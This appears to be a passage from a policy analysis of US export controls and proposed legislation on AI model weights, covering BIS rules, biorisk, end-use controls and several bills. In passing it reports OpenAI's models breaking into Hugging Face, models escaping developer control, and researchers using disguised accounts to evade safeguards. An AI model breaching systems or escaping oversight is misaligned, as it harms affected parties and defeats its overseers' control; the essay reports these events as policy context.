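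A lower threshold would have made little difference anyway, because developers typically publish specialized biological models, and BIS exempted published weights. Developers may be starting to publish less. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a trend toward proprietary data, with companies keeping some of the results private. Isomorphic Labs, for instance, attributes large improvements in its drug design system to unpublished data and methods. An export control could cover the weights of such a system if BIS set a suitable threshold, though the company already has a commercial reason to guard them.

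Filtering training data could reduce the risk from models that developers publish. The protein study found that removing viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving those proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models. Under 4E091, a developer could have published either the filtered or the unfiltered version without a license.

Specialized models are also less useful to a novice than BIS's example suggests. A protein model can help an expert choose which variants to test, but unlike a general language model, it doesn't explain how to run an experiment. BIS had noticed, however, that AI agents increasingly let laypeople use scientific tools that once required special training. A general model could therefore make a biological one easier to use, which is a reason to control the general model even if the biological one is public.

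### How weights differ from weapons materials

Nonproliferation controls usually target materials and equipment that are scarce and hard to reproduce. Weights have few of the properties that make such controls work:

| Item | Can inspectors count it? | Does making a weapon use it up? | How hard is it to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium or plutonium | yes, by weight | yes | requires an enrichment plant or a reactor |
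| Chemical ingredients | yes, by weight | yes | requires a chemical plant |
| Laboratory equipment | yes | no | requires a factory |
| Samples of dangerous microbes | only partly, because they grow | no | feasible for a trained laboratory |
| Model weights | no, because copies leave no trace | no | trivial |

If someone steals uranium, an inspector can notice that some is missing, and the amount stolen limits how many weapons the thief can make. Someone who copies a weights file leaves the original untouched, and one copy can serve any number of projects. Microbes are the closest comparison, since a stolen sample can grow into an unlimited supply, and governments control those too.

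Weights provide only advice, however. A group with the best model still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and the older controls still apply to many of those. These physical requirements matter most for nuclear weapons, because advice cannot replace enriched uranium or plutonium. They matter less for biological weapons, where many tools are ordinary laboratory supplies, so knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle. Weight controls could therefore add the most against biological weapons, although the most useful specialized models in biology are already public.

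### The end-use controls that apply without 4E091

BIS did not need 4E091 to block a sale to a known weapons program. Under the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the control list, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and exporters may not avoid it by refusing to ask questions.

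Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 4E091 threshold. If the developer knows that a foreign customer will use the model to make nerve agents, it needs a license to send the weights, assuming weights count as software or technology. If it publishes the weights instead, these item controls don't apply, even if a weapons program is likely to download them.

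The catch-all controls are weakest against deception. A developer that sends weights to a respectable foreign laboratory needs no license under part 744, which does not require the laboratory to guard them. If the laboratory secretly passes them to a weapons program, the developer has broken no rule. 4E091 would have required the developer to have either a license or a license exception with security conditions, regardless of what it knew about the recipient.

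#### The May 2025 statement on training

On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS explained how the catch-all controls apply to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that access to advanced chips for training could help China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS listed three activities that may need a license:

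- exporting chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for customers headquartered in those places
- transferring chips that are already abroad, or changing their use, so that they serve such training
- supporting such training as an American person or company, through any contract, service or job

The requirement applies only if the party knows both that the chips or services will help train a model for such a customer and that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The three items on BIS's list mention only the training. The condition about the model's use is in the sentence that introduces the list, so a quick reader could mistake the statement for a general ban on training Chinese models.

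Baker McKenzie concludes that companies in these situations should actively confirm that the model has no such purpose. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS's companion guidance recommends checks on new customers and on cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. BIS also warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training such models, even if the company had broken no rule. Exporters generally need a license to send US items to listed companies.

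The purpose of a general model is hard to know in advance. A Chinese company could train one model and sell it to both hospitals and the army, and a cloud provider in Malaysia would rarely see evidence of the sale to the army. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduced this problem in its November 2026 rule, which it justified partly by the risk that AI would help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. The new section 744.24 requires a license for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the exporter knows of no weapons purpose. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems.

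BIS has not made a comparable change for weights. The May 2025 statement is about chips and services for training, and its examples don't include running a finished model. A supplier who knew a customer was running a model for a weapons program would still need a license under the catch-all controls. But someone who had obtained the weights secretly would have no reason to tell the supplier about the program, and would need far fewer chips to run the model than to train one.

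### Whom the control would have delayed

Small groups, such as the terrorist organization in BIS's warning, probably have the most to gain from a model's advice, because they lack experts. They are also the least able to steal weights from a well-guarded company. American developers were not going to sell their best weights to such a group, so 4E091 could have helped mainly by keeping copies out of poorly guarded data centers abroad. If it had prevented a leak there, the group would have had to wait perhaps three to seven months for an open model of similar ability.

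Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons. Government programs have laboratories and trained scientists, so the trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help them. AI could help them more than it helps novices, because experts can recognize bad advice and carry out good advice. These governments' intelligence services can also try to steal weights or use hosted models under false names.

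Weight controls would have delayed a Chinese program no longer than it took Chinese models to catch up with American closed ones. Russia and North Korea can download the same Chinese models, so their delay would have been about as long. In the meantime, researchers in any of these countries could have used American models through disguised accounts, as the scientists in Anthropic's report did. A license requirement for weights would have delayed those researchers only on work that the hosted models' safeguards blocked.

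The control might have affected groups like the one in Yemen more. They have engineers and hardware but no AI industry, and perhaps no means of breaking into a leading developer. If the weights stay closed, a developer can interrupt their work by banning their accounts. Open models limit the value of these bans too, especially when the group was not using the best closed model.

The delay would be more useful if researchers tested new models during it. METR says a four-person team spent more than a year preparing the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million. It expects later trials to be quicker and proposes running them about twice a year. At that pace, a lead of three to seven months leaves time for roughly one trial before an equally capable open model appears. If the trial found a serious danger, American developers could strengthen the safeguards on their hosted models and filter the data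 for their next open models, but the US government could not require Moonshot to do the same.

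## Proposals for new controls on weights

No entry on the Commerce Control List has named model weights since November 19, 2026. BIS could write a new one under its existing powers, but most other proposals need an act of Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### A temporary entry on the control list

Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that BIS use ECCN 0Y521 for AI models. BIS created this series in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry or agreed on one with other governments. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, the Commerce Department must determine that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. BIS then describes the item in a supplement to the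 list, and exporters need a license for every country except Canada.

The listing expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to a group of countries that coordinates export rules. After that, the under secretary has to find that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy. An item whose listing expires becomes EAR99 and usually needs no license.

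BIS has already used the series for AI software. In January 2020 it listed, as 0D521, software that trains neural networks to find objects such as vehicles and houses in geospatial images. The entry covered only programs with four specified features, including a graphical interface for marking the objects, so a developer could check its product against the text. BIS extended the listing more than once.

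Mayer Brown proposes that BIS identify which technical parameters of AI models concern the government and publish them as thresholds. The firm doesn't say what the thresholds should be. A count of training operations is the easiest to check, but it would bring back the problems of the 10^26 threshold. A score on a named test of cyber abilities would be closer to what worried officials in June, but a developer wouldn't know whether it needed a license until it had trained the model.

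The one-year limit would suit weights better than it suits most goods. Open models have been catching up with closed ones in three to seven months, so an entry that described the best closed models would probably describe freely downloadable ones a year later. BIS would have to decide every year whether the control still made sense, which it was not required to do for 4E091.

A 0Y521 entry would not affect published weights, because the regulations do not cover them. Foreign customers could also still use a model online, unless Commerce again treated access as an export. In the June 18 letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked whether Commerce meant to apply its control to other developers and, if so, whether it would invite comments first. A 0Y521 entry would apply to every developer, but BIS could adopt it without inviting comments. BIS has not announced such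 an entry for weights.

### New powers over exports

Before BIS wrote 4E091, Congress considered a bill to address the legal questions about weights. The ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024, would have amended ECRA to give Commerce explicit authority over exports of AI systems. It defined these systems by dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and set no threshold for the number of operations used in training. Commerce could also have required licenses for Americans who helped foreigners develop such systems. The bill had no exemption for open-weight models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but it lapsed in January 2025, less than two weeks before BIS listed weights under its existing powers.

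A law of this kind would make it much less important whether weights are software or technology. The definition it needs could be short. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft on AI safety, defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that turn input data into predictions. The draft isn't about exports, but if ECRA used the same definition and named AI models as items that Commerce may control, Commerce would no longer have to show that weights are necessary for making or using something else.

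According to Mayer Brown, the Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access, over the internet, to items subject to the EAR. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. But a closed model on a developer's server may also be subject to the EAR, so the bill could give Commerce the power over online use that the department claimed in its letter to Anthropic. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which models and users were covered. Those rules would not cover published weights.

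The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It had probably not become law by November, when BIS dealt with rented computing power by licensing the chips instead.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure in January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban exports of AI technology to China and imports from China, and bar Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Because the ban depends on the country involved, it would apply to a student's small model as well as to Claude Fable 5. The bill also does not distinguish between open and closed models, so an American who posted weights where people in China could download them might be making an illegal export, and a company that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro might be making an illegal import. That reading would conflict with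 the administration's wish for more American open models. The bill has not passed either chamber.

#### A bill against distillation

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models, which a license requirement for weights does not prevent. Targeting whoever distills a model also makes more sense than punishing the developer they deceived, although American officials have little power over a company in Hangzhou.

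The bill's stated purpose does not cover open-weight models or models with foreign owners. Congress Docket (2026), an unofficial bill tracker, shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on April 22, a week after the bill was introduced. The tracker lists no vote by the full House.

### Review before release

A government can also examine a model before anyone outside the developer can use it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary version of this and directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework. The order also provides for early access by trusted partners.

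The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and so doesn't restrict the publication of weights. Its effect on transfers is less clear. Writing in Lawfare in October, Conner lists among the open questions whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, it is partly an unpublished export control, and a developer might need the US government's agreement before letting British officials test a new model.

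#### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, while conceding that no single step creates one. Conner cites the June letter to Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI opened to the public only after the administration had approved a broad launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order a de facto preapproval system when Trump signed it, and saw the events of June as confirmation.

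A developer that refused to cooperate would not have broken any rule, although, as Conner says, the June letter gave developers a strong reason to cooperate. Officials would have needed a separate legal basis to stop a developer that refused. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without a new law or existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke. The June letter relied on ECRA, which covers exports and not releases to Americans, so an attempt to block a release inside the United States would have a weaker legal basis than the letter did.

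The Center for American Progress asks Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would apply whatever legal authority an administration used, and would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

The White House and several leading companies have since added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a voluntary path toward self-regulation and welcomes it in many ways, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

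#### Mandatory review

Several bills would make review compulsory. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 18. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency full access before release, so that the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems, which would restrict the use of those weights without controlling who can obtain them.

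A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses the same measure as 4E091. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their developers would have to hand over the weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, they would be 25 times bigger after two years, and Congress might not agree on a new threshold in that time.

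Giving evaluators the weights creates another copy that someone could steal. Officials can run many tests on the developer's machines instead. If they need the weights themselves, it would make sense to hold their systems to a security standard at least as strict as the developer's.

Other lawmakers want the government to have the power to intervene later. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, House members proposed letting it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power could work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it could do little about weights that are already on computers abroad.

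#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as summarized in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model's release or use could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

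Under the proposal, independent evaluators would check models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. If courts read that limit as covering export licenses, Lutnick could not have restricted Fable 5 by letter.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research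 group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

These objections are especially serious for open weights. Suppose a company plans to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Commerce would struggle to call the harm imminent, because the harm depends on what a later user does. But an order issued after publication would be useless. With a closed model, Commerce could wait for better evidence and return to court.

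The draft puts the burden of proof on the government and has a judge decide, a strength that critics pay little attention to. This is close to what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*. Congress could keep both features and replace "imminent" with a standard suited to model weights, which cannot be retrieved once released.

Hashim also criticizes the draft for never letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as also explaining that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic wants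 in law. Mowshowitz replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. The revised wording does not seem to be public, and nobody appears to have introduced the draft in Congress.

### Security duties without a license

A general duty to guard weights would apply wherever the developer kept them, including the American data centers that the storage conditions in 4E091 did not cover. It would also let the developer act without asking permission first.

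The bill that goes furthest in this direction is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, five weeks after signing the letter to Lutnick. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which are stricter for larger developers. The text of the bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their modification or exfiltration, in its definition of a "critical safety incident".

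Reporting a theft could give software companies and the government some months to fix the flaws that the stolen model is good at finding, though it would not bring the weights back. It would also provide the first reliable evidence on whether thefts happen, which the debate about export controls lacks.

The FRONTIER Act also differs from 4E091 in how it treats other models. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the same answers. BIS took the opposite view in 2025 with its floating threshold. The bill's stricter approach makes sense for an audit, which may still find a danger in a weaker model that others missed.

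In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee session to amend the FRONTIER Act and vote on it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face incident. The bill was still before Congress in late October.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and also approves of its provisions on containment failures. Both proposals would override California's SB 53, including its disclosure rule on the security of unreleased weights. If Congress passed either one with weak security provisions, it could replace that rule with weaker requirements.

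Congress could go further and apply the storage conditions from 4E091 within the United States. The government would have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop, since defenses against a criminal group cost far less than defenses against a foreign government. Congress could also adopt the floating threshold, so that the duty to secure a model's weights ends once a better model is freely available.

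### How the proposals compare

The table applies four tests to the proposals that are detailed enough to judge. Its example of security duties is SB 53, which is already in force.

| Proposal | Stated threshold | Way to update it | Open weights | Route to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0Y521 entry | technical parameters that BIS would publish | BIS can amend it; expires after a year unless extended | exempt once published | appeal within BIS; little review by courts |
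| Remote Access Security Act | none; BIS would set one | BIS regulation | exempt once published | appeal within BIS; little review by courts |
| June 2026 framework | secret | agencies revise it in private | left out | none made public |
| Anthropic's draft | $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | act of Congress | no known exemption | a court decides before any block |
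| Security duty like SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | state legislature | covers weights until release | the state must sue to collect penalties |

The framework does worst, because a developer can't find out for itself whether its model qualifies or contest the answer. Keeping the cyber benchmark's questions secret is justified, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train for the test, but that doesn't justify secrecy about who has to take the test or how long officials have to decide. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless argues that the benchmark is a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. The benchmark measures ability directly, which BIS couldn't do when it chose a threshold of 10^26 operations.

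BIS could update a 0Y521 entry within weeks, but a company that disagreed would have little ability to challenge it in court. Anthropic's draft lets the company go to court, but only Congress could change its thresholds. A law could combine the two approaches by letting BIS set technical parameters that expire after a year and having a court promptly review any refusal. That would also include much of what Vagle recommends for a licensing system.

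None of the proposals deals well with open weights. Most exclude them, which avoids the constitutional problem but leaves out the only weights a terrorist group can be sure of getting. Hawley's China bill would cover them by accident, through a ban so broad that it would be hard to enforce. The Center for American Progress has a more workable position. It would let the government restrict an open model in some cases, but require it to disclose its reasons and defend them in court. The Center does not say what evidence would justify a restriction.

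### The case for having no weight control

Some people oppose weight controls because they want American AI to spread. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program promoting exports of complete American AI packages, including models and chips. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A foreign bank that fears losing access to Claude, for example, can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep it permanently.

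That argument is stronger against the June letter than against 4E091, which would have left the bank free to use Claude over the internet. The control on weights would have been a bigger obstacle where a customer needed the model on its own machines, for instance because its government barred the data from leaving the country. Chinese developers can already offer such a customer a strong open model, while an American company would have had to apply for a license or host the model itself.

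Those who prefer chip controls focus on the chips that rivals lack. FDD Action (2026), a security advocacy group, supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write into law the ban on selling the most capable chips to foreign adversaries. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license to send advanced chips to countries of concern. A Senate version of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* (U.S. Congress), went to the Banking Committee with supporters from both parties. FDD Action doesn't argue against controlling weights, and the government could adopt both policies. The choice matters mainly because BIS is small, and officials who inspect developers' transfer records have less time to look for smuggled chips.

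There is also a political objection to giving officials this much discretion. The James Madison Institute warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can hold up a company's revenue to extract concessions. Its demands may start with safety and later extend to the model's output. An export license gives officials less leverage than a veto over release, since the company can still sell at home. But most large developers depend on foreign customers, and such pressure is hard to detect when the standard is secret. Publishing the criteria would reduce the risk but not remove it.

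The most persuasive argument against a separate control on weights is that it may add little. Developers already guard their best weights because their business depends on them. If Commerce learns that a company plans to send weights to a foreign military, it can rely on the end-use controls or send an is-informed letter. Such a letter would be easier to defend than the one to Anthropic because sending a file abroad is plainly an export, if weights count as software or technology.

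Those powers work only if someone knows about the danger beforehand. Without a standing license requirement, a developer would not have to tell Commerce if it sold a copy of its weights to a company in a country that is not under embargo.
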